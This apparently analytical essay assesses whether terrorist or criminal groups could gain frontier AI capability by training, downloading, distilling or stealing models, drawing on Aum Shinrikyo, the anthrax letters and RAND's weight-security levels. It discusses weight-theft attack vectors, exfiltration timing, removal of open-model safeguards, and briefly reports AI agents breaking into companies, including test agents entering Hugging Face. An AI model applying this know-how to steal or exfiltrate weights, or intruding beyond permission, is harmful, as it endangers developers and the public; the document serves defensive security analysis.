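Aum is the standard example of a group that built its own weapons, but it also worked hard to steal technical information. In November 1994 police arrested followers on suspicion of breaking into the electronics company NEC for information on lasers. The man they linked to the burglary had floor plans of six major electronics firms and the names of dozens of cult members who worked for electronics and chemical companies. A month later, cult members in Japan's armed forces helped Aum break into a Mitsubishi factory to look for documents on tanks and artillery. Former cult members told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Aum had recruited about 100 serving and former members of the armed forces, though the forces admitted to only 20.

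The thefts continued after the subway attack. RAND reports that in 2000 Japanese police found the cult had broken into classified computer networks and copied information about nuclear facilities in several countries. Software companies connected with Aum had also written programs for Japanese corporations and government bodies, and used this work to collect details of nuclear fuel shipments. Although these programmers worked for suppliers, they were insiders for security purposes.

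No one has shown that any of this stolen information gave Aum a working weapon. The most consequential inside help came from sympathisers in the armed forces, who warned the cult that police were about to raid its buildings. The Senate investigators say this warning prompted the subway attack. A group with a billion dollars and followers inside well-protected organisations can still be unable to seize the particular thing it needs.

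### The letters and the case against Bruce Ivins

The anthrax letters were addressed to the television journalist Tom Brokaw, the *New York Post* and two US senators. Between 4 October and 20 November 2001, 22 people fell ill with anthrax. Half caught it by inhaling the bacteria, including all five who died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

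The investigation took 600,000 hours of work and more than 10,000 interviews on six continents. Investigators eventually settled on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins took his own life in July 2008 while the FBI was preparing charges (CIDRAP News, *NRC*, 2011), so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department concluded that he acted alone and closed the case in February 2010.

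Much of the scientific case depended on a flask of anthrax spores called RMR-1029, which the institute had held since 1997. Bacteria from the letters included several unusual genetic variants. The FBI collected samples of the same strain, known as Ames, from laboratories around the world and tested them for these variants. The results pointed to the flask as the source of the anthrax in the letters.

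At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed this work. It agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered it, but it found the link to the flask weaker than the Justice Department had stated. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently, which investigators had not rigorously explored. The FBI's instructions to laboratories were also too imprecise to ensure that they all prepared their samples the same way. David Relman, the committee's vice chair, told reporters that the evidence supported a link but did not "definitively demonstrate" one, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011).

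Late in its work, the committee received limited information about an undisclosed overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Some samples from the site had shown inconsistent traces of Ames DNA, though no live bacteria, and the committee thought the data deserved a more thorough review.

This does not clear Ivins. The committee examined only the biological, chemical and physical evidence, not the rest of the criminal investigation, and took no position on anyone's guilt. Bunn and Sagan treat the case as a failure to act on warnings. They write that therapists had found Ivins highly dangerous, but nobody reviewed their records, and that nobody acted when subordinates said they were afraid of him. His colleagues had been used to his eccentricity for years. These warnings were good reasons to keep him away from anthrax, but they are not evidence that he mailed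 the letters.

The anthrax case is relevant to seizing even if the FBI was wrong about Ivins. Laboratories had shared the Ames strain since its discovery in a dead Texas cow in 1981, so the sender very probably got it from a laboratory, directly or through someone else. Only the claim that the culprit was an authorised insider depends on Ivins's guilt.

### How the two compare

| Effort | People and money | Time | Deaths | When the authorities acted |
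|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Aum's nuclear programme | Envoys to Russia, 25 people sent to Australia | From 1992 | 0 | After the Tokyo attack |
| Aum's biological programme | A few scientists with a rich cult behind them | From 1990, with a break | 0 | After the Tokyo attack |
| Aum's chemical programme | Much of a 300-strong science ministry | About five years | About 20 | Within two days of the Tokyo attack |
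| Anthrax letters | One employee, on the Justice Department's account | Unknown | 5 | About seven years after the letters |

Judged by deaths alone, building was the more effective route. Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, concludes that non-state groups are capable of making chemical and biological agents, and Aum showed this for chemical weapons. Aum spent years building its own capability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such groups will always seize one. It most likely chose to build because it had suitable chemists and could buy the equipment, so it did not need to steal weapons from an army.

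Aum killed about four times as many people as the letters did, but it had hundreds of times the staff and a fortune to spend, although its science ministry also had other projects. The fairest comparison is between the two anthrax efforts, and Aum's killed nobody. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, infers from the cult's failure that a biological weapon capable of mass casualties is much harder to make than many people had alleged.

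Access alone may not explain why the anthrax letters succeeded where Aum failed. The person who sent the letters had a dangerous strain and, presumably, the skill to work with it, while Aum seems to have had neither. Bleek thinks the cult would probably have failed even with the right bacteria. The National Research Council found that the flask could not have been the immediate source of the material in the letters, so if Ivins used it, he still had to do more laboratory work. The committee could not say how skilled the sender was, and thought the preparation might have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. A thief who stole the flask but had no training in microbiology might have done no better than Aum.

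Stolen model weights are a finished product, which is one reason to expect them to be more useful to an unskilled group than stolen bacteria. But the group might still be unable to act on the model's advice, as the failure of Aum's biologists suggests.

### Two unusual cases

Aum and the sender of the letters are the only two non-state actors known to have tried to make and release this type of biological weapon, which is too few to calculate a rate. Both are known because they carried out attacks. A group that tried to build a weapon and gave up might have left no trace, and case studies leave out the many scientists who handled dangerous bacteria and never misused them.

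Aum's members searched the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla for a machine that could cause earthquakes, and Asahara had predicted that Armageddon would begin in 1995, which gave his weapons programmes a deadline. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) say that fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leadership held back its nuclear and chemical work. A more disciplined group with the same money might do better. Danzig and colleagues compare dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded (CNAS, 2011).

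The letters are a poor guide to what terrorist groups will do. If the Justice Department was right, Ivins was an insider acting on his own initiative, like the nuclear workers who stole uranium, and a group cannot count on such a person turning up.

The cases suggest that builders give the authorities more chances to intervene. Aum needed land, factories and hundreds of workers, and in 1993 its neighbours complained to the police about a foul smell. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Japan's strong legal protection for religious groups also helped the cult operate with little interference. But in late 1990 police detained three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. Aum assumed a raid was coming, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not revive the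 biological programme until 1992.

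## Training a model or downloading one

Aum Shinrikyo was able to make sarin because it could recruit chemists and buy laboratory equipment. A group that wanted to train its own frontier model would find the people and equipment much harder to get. But it could instead download one of the powerful models that several companies now publish, an option Aum didn't have.

### What building takes

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of what that money must buy, most clearly computing power, is scarce at any price. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They conclude that states with little existing capability cannot train such models at the leaders' pace.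 A terrorist group is worse placed than almost any government. Even successful companies can struggle to get chips. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using banned Nvidia chips.

Training also takes a vast amount of data. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that training data per active weight in open-weight language models has roughly tripled every year since 2022. Much of the raw text is free online, but somebody has to collect, clean and select it.

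Few engineers have trained a frontier model, and AI companies pay them very well. A terrorist group can't recruit them openly, and clever people from neighbouring fields may be a poor substitute, as they were in Aum's biological programme.

Developers rarely disclose how much computing a model needed. One exception is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. A comment on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) adds that the total includes post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to solve problems and act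 as an assistant. Vladimir Nesov replied that the wording leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

Renting enough chip time to perform 10^26 operations would cost roughly $83 million. This assumes that a chip sustains 10^15 operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, both round numbers chosen for illustration. At that speed, one chip would need about 3,200 years, and 30,000 chips would need five or six weeks. If the estimate is roughly right, most of a budget of several hundred million dollars goes on other things, such as experiments, abandoned attempts, data and salaries. A group copying a known design could skip some of the experiments, but it would have to work out for itself whatever the original developer had kept secret.

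### When a small group could afford it

Woodward and Rogoyski say that the cost of building a frontier model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. But the cost of matching any particular model falls, because researchers find ways to get the same result from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

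If a model costs $300 million to build today and that cost shrinks sixfold every year, a group with $5 million to spend could afford to build it in about 2.3 years. The cost would have to fall by a factor of 60, and it falls by a factor of 6^t after t years, so t = ln(60)/ln(6), or about 2.3.

The table repeats the calculation for other budgets and rates of improvement. Each entry is the number of years before the group could afford a model that costs $300 million today.

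| The group's budget | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 million | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| $5 million | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| $50 million | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| $120 million | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

At the sixfold rate, a group with five times as much money would wait only about 11 months less. The starting cost has a similarly small effect. If a group with $5 million had to pay only for the final computation, estimated above at $83 million, it would wait about 1.6 years instead of 2.3.

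These short waits support the view that falling costs will eventually make building practical. backslashN draws a similar lesson from Kaplan's figure. Many proposals for international AI agreements rely on governments monitoring the largest computing centres. backslashN argues that if a frontier model needs as little as 10^26 operations, centres too small for anyone to be watching may soon be able to train a dangerous model, and perhaps already can.

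### Why the real wait would probably be longer

The example assumes that the whole $300 million cost falls sixfold each year, but the estimate by Ho and colleagues applies to computing. Salaries don't fall when algorithms improve. If staff accounted for $60 million of the cost and that amount stayed the same, a group with $5 million could never afford to train the model. Believers might work for nothing, as many of Aum's followers did, but the group would have to find believers with the necessary skills.

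AI may weaken this obstacle. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes an internal test in which the company's newest model taught a simulated human body to walk. At first the figure collapsed within seconds. The model analysed its experiments, diagnosed the problems and refined the controller until the figure walked for 11.2 seconds. The developer ran this demonstration itself, and the task was far smaller than training a frontier model, but a group would otherwise have needed a specialist for this sort of work.

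A small team would also miss some of the improvements. The sixfold estimate covers a field led by rich companies, which keep many of their best methods secret. Some improvements may help only in very large training runs, so a team with a few hundred chips would not benefit from them. If a run failed, a company could start again, but a group that had saved up for one attempt would have no money left. Cheaper chips would help a newcomer, and Ho and colleagues' figure leaves out hardware prices. On balance, 2.3 years looks optimistic for a newcomer, though I would not put much weight on any replacement figure.

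By the time the group succeeded, its model would match the frontier of more than two years earlier. With $5 million today, it could train a model that roughly matches the frontier of 16 to 20 months ago, if the cost of frontier models has risen two to three and a half times in the past year and methods have improved sixfold. Such a model might still be dangerous, but the group could download a better one for free.

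### The free alternative

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and then put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-weight model that the company released in July. K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). No earlier open-weight model had come as close to the top.

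Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open model, he found the first closed model on public sale that had scored at least as well on an index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

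Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, using its own index of general capability, found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. This may be because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. If so, scores on public tests overstate what open models can do.

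For a group interested in hacking, how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity matters more than how far they lag in general. Epoch AI put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October, when the best open-weight model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similar lag in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks with no active defenders. It warns against drawing conclusions about other dangerous skills, so these figures are weak evidence about biological weapons.

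These lags make training a model a poor investment. At the sixfold rate, the $300 million model would still cost about $190 million to train after three months and $120 million after six. A group would therefore need well over $100 million to train a model before it could download an equivalent, and only an organisation with a fortune like Aum's could consider that.

Running the downloaded model is cheap by comparison. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs rented servers, but a group could avoid renting them by waiting for a smaller model with similar abilities. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year.

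### Safeguards on a published model

People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and in AISI's tests of open-weight models the safeguards were hardly an obstacle. Some models may have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety organisation.

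Constantin reports that Moonshot tried a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the full data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the published version solved 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent three months earlier. The removal evidently had some effect, but a small one compared with the improvement between versions, presumably because general programming skill carries over to hacking. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so a group that found Kimi too limited could download that instead.

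The jump from 33.3 to 81 per cent raises the possibility that a group could download a model and make it much more dangerous through further training. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from this later training. But Moonshot used substantially more computing for this stage than it had for Kimi K3, and trained the model across hundreds of subject areas. A small group could train for a single skill at lower cost, but it would need people who knew that skill well enough to tell good answers from bad ones.

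### Copying through distillation

Distillation may be a cheaper way to build a model. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of requests, since at least late 2024. The agencies say that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and lets them train frontier models much faster and more cheaply. However, these American agencies are accusing commercial rivals of American firms, and the size of the saving is hard to check from outside.

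A criminal gang could easily afford the answers themselves. Willison puts the price of Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million tokens of output, twice that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a billion tokens from Claude would cost $20,000. The gang would have more trouble collecting the answers without losing its accounts, checking their quality, and training another model on them. That second model must already be capable, or it will learn little from the answers. The companies named in the advisory had large models, computing centres and research staff before they began. The agencies also describe teams spreading their requests over many providers to avoid detection.

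Distillation also suits a company better than a terrorist group. A company that wants a competitive product mostly needs examples of good programming and reasoning, which any customer can get from the American models. A terrorist group wants help with weapons, which safeguards are meant to withhold. It could hope that general reasoning ability would carry over to dangerous subjects, but it can get that ability by downloading a model. If the American agencies are right about Moonshot and Z.ai, anyone who downloads Kimi or GLM already gets the benefits of distillation without doing it.

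### Do open weights make theft pointless?

A group that can download a model nearly as good as the best for free has little reason to risk prison by stealing one. This argument has become much stronger during 2026. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. That is serious help for an attacker. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also mentions that researchers at Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is weaker evidence, since an open-source agent can run on a closed model and the attacker may have been a state.

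The main reply is that the published lags compare open models with closed models already on sale. A thief who broke into a developer's computers might find something newer. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally than Z.ai and Moonshot, and that the American companies tend to take months to release theirs. If a company held a model back for three months, open models that trailed its public models by six or seven months in cyber capability would trail its best model by nine or ten.

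Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in what the models can do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3 in July, which used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside web browsers. The best closed models gained full control of the target, the most severe outcome, on about 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less from them. A thief could also remove safeguards, so this is the right comparison for theft. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably narrowed the difference since, judging by Moonshot's own test. The Center for AI Standards and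 Innovation (CAISI), the American partner in the joint test, had reached a similar verdict on GLM-5.2. It thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The value of those extra months depends on what the group wants to do. They are valuable in cybersecurity because a model that finds unknown flaws is most useful before defenders have used a similar one to find and repair them. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for this reason. A criminal gang with a stolen model could attack during that period, but if it waited for the free version, more of the flaws would already be repaired. A software update can't protect people from a biological weapon, so a group that wanted help with one would lose much less by waiting. A group as patient as Aum could wait six months for a download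 and avoid the risks of stealing the model.

Groups would have more reason to steal models if developers stopped publishing their most dangerous ones. Moonshot's cuts are a small sign of this. Another is that Axios reported in August that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, though by October Epoch AI was counting it among the open-weight models. If Z.ai had kept it restricted, a group that wanted that particular model would have had to seize it.

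## Stealing model weights from a frontier developer

Whether a group could steal a model it can't download depends on how well the developer protects the weights. In 2024 RAND created scales for grading both attackers and defences, and people who work on AI security now use them widely.

### How RAND graded attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for national security bodies and another six in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats.

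With their help, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Most would be familiar to any security specialist, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Seven involve physical access to machines, and five involve influencing people, for instance through bribery or extortion. Only five, including distillation, are specific to AI. The researchers included a method if it had worked against a real target, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

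The experts then scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each method was for each grade of attacker. The grades run from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). Each grade has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, made up mainly of the measures needed against the methods that such attackers could use.

| Attacker grade | Typical attackers | What the matching security level offers |
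|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | SL1 can probably stop them |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 can probably stop most of them |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can probably stop them |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 can probably stop most of them |
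| OC5 | The most capable states in a handful of top-priority operations | SL5 could plausibly stop most of them |

The grades describe operations, not organisations, so a half-hearted attempt by a skilled gang counts as OC2. A terrorist group's attempt would be OC3 at best, and most such groups have no hackers close to the level that OC3 suggests.

### Eight methods out of 38

According to RAND, only eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for every attacker up to OC3 but feasible for states. As many as 30 are therefore open, at least in principle, to some criminal gang, terrorist organisation or insider, though states have better odds with many of them. This is the study's best evidence that a non-state group could steal a model.

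It is weaker evidence than it appears, because any score above 1 counts as feasible. The scores also describe the most capable attacker in each grade, and OC3 includes both employees who have access to the weights but can't hack and gangs who can hack but have no access. A method may have received its score because an employee could use it, which doesn't help a gang that hasn't recruited one.

The experts also had to imagine an easy target, an average technology company at SL1. Such a company encrypts its weights and asks staff for a second proof of identity at login, but its security team may be a single person. A frontier developer should be much harder to attack.

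Finally, each score covers only one step. RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. Mueller argues that completing the long series of steps in a nuclear plot is much harder than completing any one of them, and the same applies here. If a theft took five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, it would succeed about 3 per cent of the time.

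However, computer thieves can make more attempts than nuclear thieves. Somebody caught with uranium goes to prison, whereas a hacker working from another country may be able to try again the next day. With 20 independent attempts at those odds, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 47 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because a defence that stops one attacker will often stop the next, so attempts on the same company are not fully independent. Even so, the number of steps should reassure a developer less than it reassures the manager of a uranium store.

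The experts agreed much more about attackers up to OC3 than about states, so the scores most relevant to non-state groups are the least disputed. They had little confidence in anyone's estimates for AI-specific attack methods. They generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger.

### Two leaks and no confirmed theft

People sometimes cite two leaks of model weights as thefts. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted a copy online. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND counts one of these leaks, or arguably both, as a case in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time.

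Meta and Mistral had both given copies of their models to outsiders, so nobody had to break into either company. Their own security could not protect a copy on somebody else's computer. A company at SL3 would not give any outside service access to its weights. As far as anyone knows, neither leak released a dangerous capability, and Meta published LLaMA's successor itself a few months later. But if a more dangerous model leaked in the same way, a terrorist group could download it.

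Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. Intruders have got into frontier companies, but they are not known to have taken a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the companies' defences, describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model, which is hijacking rather than stealing.

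The lack of confirmed thefts is stronger evidence that non-state groups haven't stolen model weights than that states haven't. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A spy agency with a stolen model has good reason to keep the theft secret. A criminal gang would probably want to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and a terrorist group would want to use them, so either would be more likely to reveal the theft.

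### How well the leading companies protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its account in the Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems.

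That objection is reasonable, since much of SL3 concerns internal arrangements that an outsider would struggle to see, such as how many people can copy the weights. But an outsider could miss weaknesses as easily as strengths. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully" at SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies slightly higher, as broadly equivalent to SL3.

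Press coverage mostly treated this as a story about China, because SL3 is not meant to stop a state. For non-state theft, it matters more that the companies were rated "just below" SL3. A company at SL3 can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders, but one below that level can't count on stopping either. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes that the companies' existing safeguards may be effective against cybercriminals and other non-state attackers. The rating would support that claim only if the companies had reached SL3.

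Faisal reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the company's security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 as not good enough. The company treated two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine newly discovered software flaws. It added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. RAND places insiders in OC3, so a company that can't stop sophisticated ones may not have fully reached SL3, depending on what "sophisticated" means. It could still be well protected against a criminal gang without an insider.

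SL3 requires a lot of discipline from a company whose researchers are used to moving quickly. Authorised staff may work with the weights only in ways that make copying difficult. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own programs on the machines that hold the weights, with a strict limit on how much data can leave. No more than 50 could handle the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 could make copies. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code, similar to the two-person rule that might have stopped Smirnov at Luch. The security team would have at least two dozen members, or 5 per cent of the company's staff if that is more.

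The experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that a company could not protect its weights unless it cut the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights, which raise an alarm when an intruder opens them. A company at SL3 would plant decoys, but many experts believe they don't work.

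### Whether AI has outdated the scores

RAND scored the methods as they stood in 2024 and warned that some might become much more feasible. AI models have since become far better at hacking. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of a model made by its rival Anthropic, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Companies run these programmes to encourage outsiders to report flaws, and SL2 requires them.

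A month later, eSecurity Planet reported that Cathedral, a security start-up, had used AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) to enter Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral said the agents got in through another company's software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the agents had not reached its model weights. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, according to the evaluator METR.

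A careful company keeps its business systems well apart from the machines that hold the weights, so neither Hacktron nor Cathedral has shown that a small team with an AI model could steal a frontier model. They have shown how few people it takes to gain initial access. Three researchers at a small firm are far from a crime syndicate, and OpenAI is presumably better defended than the average company that the experts had in mind when they gave their scores. The scores for OC3 might still be about right, but AI may have given many more people the abilities of an OC3 attacker.

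The cost of an attack has probably fallen too. In an illustrative estimate, RAND put the cost of buying or developing one serious flaw in the Chrome browser at $500,000. The Firefox attacks that Epoch AI reported from GLM-5.3 cost roughly $1,000 each. These figures are not directly comparable, because GLM-5.3 started from flaws that Firefox's developers had already found and repaired, and finding an unknown flaw is harder. But a gap this large suggests that at least some of the work has become much cheaper.

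Flaws that are easy to obtain would be a particular problem for a company at SL3, which requires two independent layers of security so that the weights stay safe if an attacker gets through one. RAND asks for four layers at SL4, partly because state hackers have large stocks of flaws that nobody else knows about. If AI gives a criminal gang a similar stock, two layers may be too few, and a company could meet every requirement of SL3 without being safe from the attackers SL3 is supposed to stop.

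States are also using these tools. The Jerusalem Post, citing a *New York Times* report, says hackers tied to China are suspected of breaching sensitive CIA and FBI networks with Artex, an AI-powered tool that can automate attacks on many organisations in rapid succession. This is weak evidence of what gangs can do now. But software can spread more easily than a state's trained workforce, and a gang that obtained such a tool would have less need to recruit skilled hackers.

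Two things limit this change. Twelve of the 38 methods depend on physical access or on influencing people, and an AI model can't physically remove a hard drive from a guarded building. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix their own flaws, and the leading developers have unreleased models that are better at this than their public ones. On balance, the 2024 scores are probably too low for the digital methods and still roughly right for the others.

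### Getting terabytes out unnoticed

A thief who gains access to a model's weights still has to copy them out, and the large file size slows this down. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the company limits the data leaving the machines that hold them to 100 kilobytes a second. Two terabytes is 2 × 10^12 bytes, so the transfer would take 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 231 days, giving the security team time to notice it. Compression shortens the transfer, so RAND advises companies to set their limits as though the weights took up no more than a tenth of their actual size.

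Its proposed limits are much tighter than 100 kilobytes a second. The table applies them to the full 2 terabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Where it would apply | Time to remove 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---:|
| 100 kilobytes a second | The example above | 231 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month | SL5, from a completely isolated network | 3.3 years |
| 5 per cent of the weights a year | SL4, across all connections | 20 years |
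| 1 per cent of the weights a year | SL3, for staff who run their own programs on the weights | 100 years |

The SL5 limit looks looser than the others, but several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and such transfers are supposed to be rare. The limit is also a fixed amount, so it becomes stricter as models grow, and for a model larger than 12 terabytes it would be tighter than the SL4 limit. The SL3 limit is the strictest in the table but covers only one of the ways staff may use the weights, whereas the SL4 limit covers every connection and is enforced by hardware.

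These limits work roughly like radiation detectors at the gate of a uranium plant, because even a copied file has to leave by some route. A patient thief might hide a slow transfer in a company's normal traffic, much as Smirnov hid his thefts in Luch's permitted losses. Setting the limit as a percentage was a mistake at Luch, but it makes more sense for weights, because a thief needs a large part of the file, however big it is. RAND doubts that 1 per cent of a model would be much use to anyone, though it warns that this could change. The limits would also fail if much smaller models became dangerous, since even a slow connection can carry a small file.

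The main objection to output limits is that a company has to send out data to serve its customers. A limit of 5 per cent of 2 terabytes a year would allow about 3.2 kilobytes a second, or some 800 tokens of plain text, which is enough to serve 16 customers at once at 50 tokens a second each. A company might manage if the limit applied to each server separately, but not if it applied to a whole data centre. The experts argued heatedly about this. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would do it great harm. The objection is much weaker for research machines, which don't serve customers.

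A limit can be worthwhile if it delays theft until open-weight models catch up. Those models are six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a thief who needed 231 days to remove a public model would finish after an equivalent was available to download. If the developer had kept the model to itself for three months, the thief would still finish before an equivalent was published. At the SL4 limit, the theft would be pointless in either case, unless nobody ever published a model with the same abilities.

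Limits on network traffic do not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device or abusing their permission to copy them. SL3 therefore also requires regular searches of the premises for unauthorised devices, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy.

### What SL4 and SL5 would demand

At SL4 the company would keep its weights on machines physically separate from everything else, with a few closely managed connections. Nobody could bring a phone or laptop near them. Every request from outside would go through specialised hardware that is too simple to run an intruder's programs. Any change to the software that controls access would take effect only after at least a day, so that colleagues had time to see and block it. The security team would have about 100 members, including at least ten with direct experience of state-level hacking. It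 would have the authority to overrule product managers and the company's leadership.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, an SL4 measure, is valuable. It keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of the chip, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. An intruder who took over the rest of the machine would find no readable weights to copy. The technology was not ready for widespread use in AI chips in mid-2024, and the versions then available did not protect against someone who could physically tamper with the chip.

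SL5 is much stricter. Armed guards would protect the machines at all times, nobody could work on them alone, and senior officials would have personal protection against threats and extortion. The company would need eight independent layers of security. For models in public use, RAND proposes tamper-proof devices that can run and adjust a model but can't release its weights, though it knew of no such device. In 2024, it concluded that no company could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

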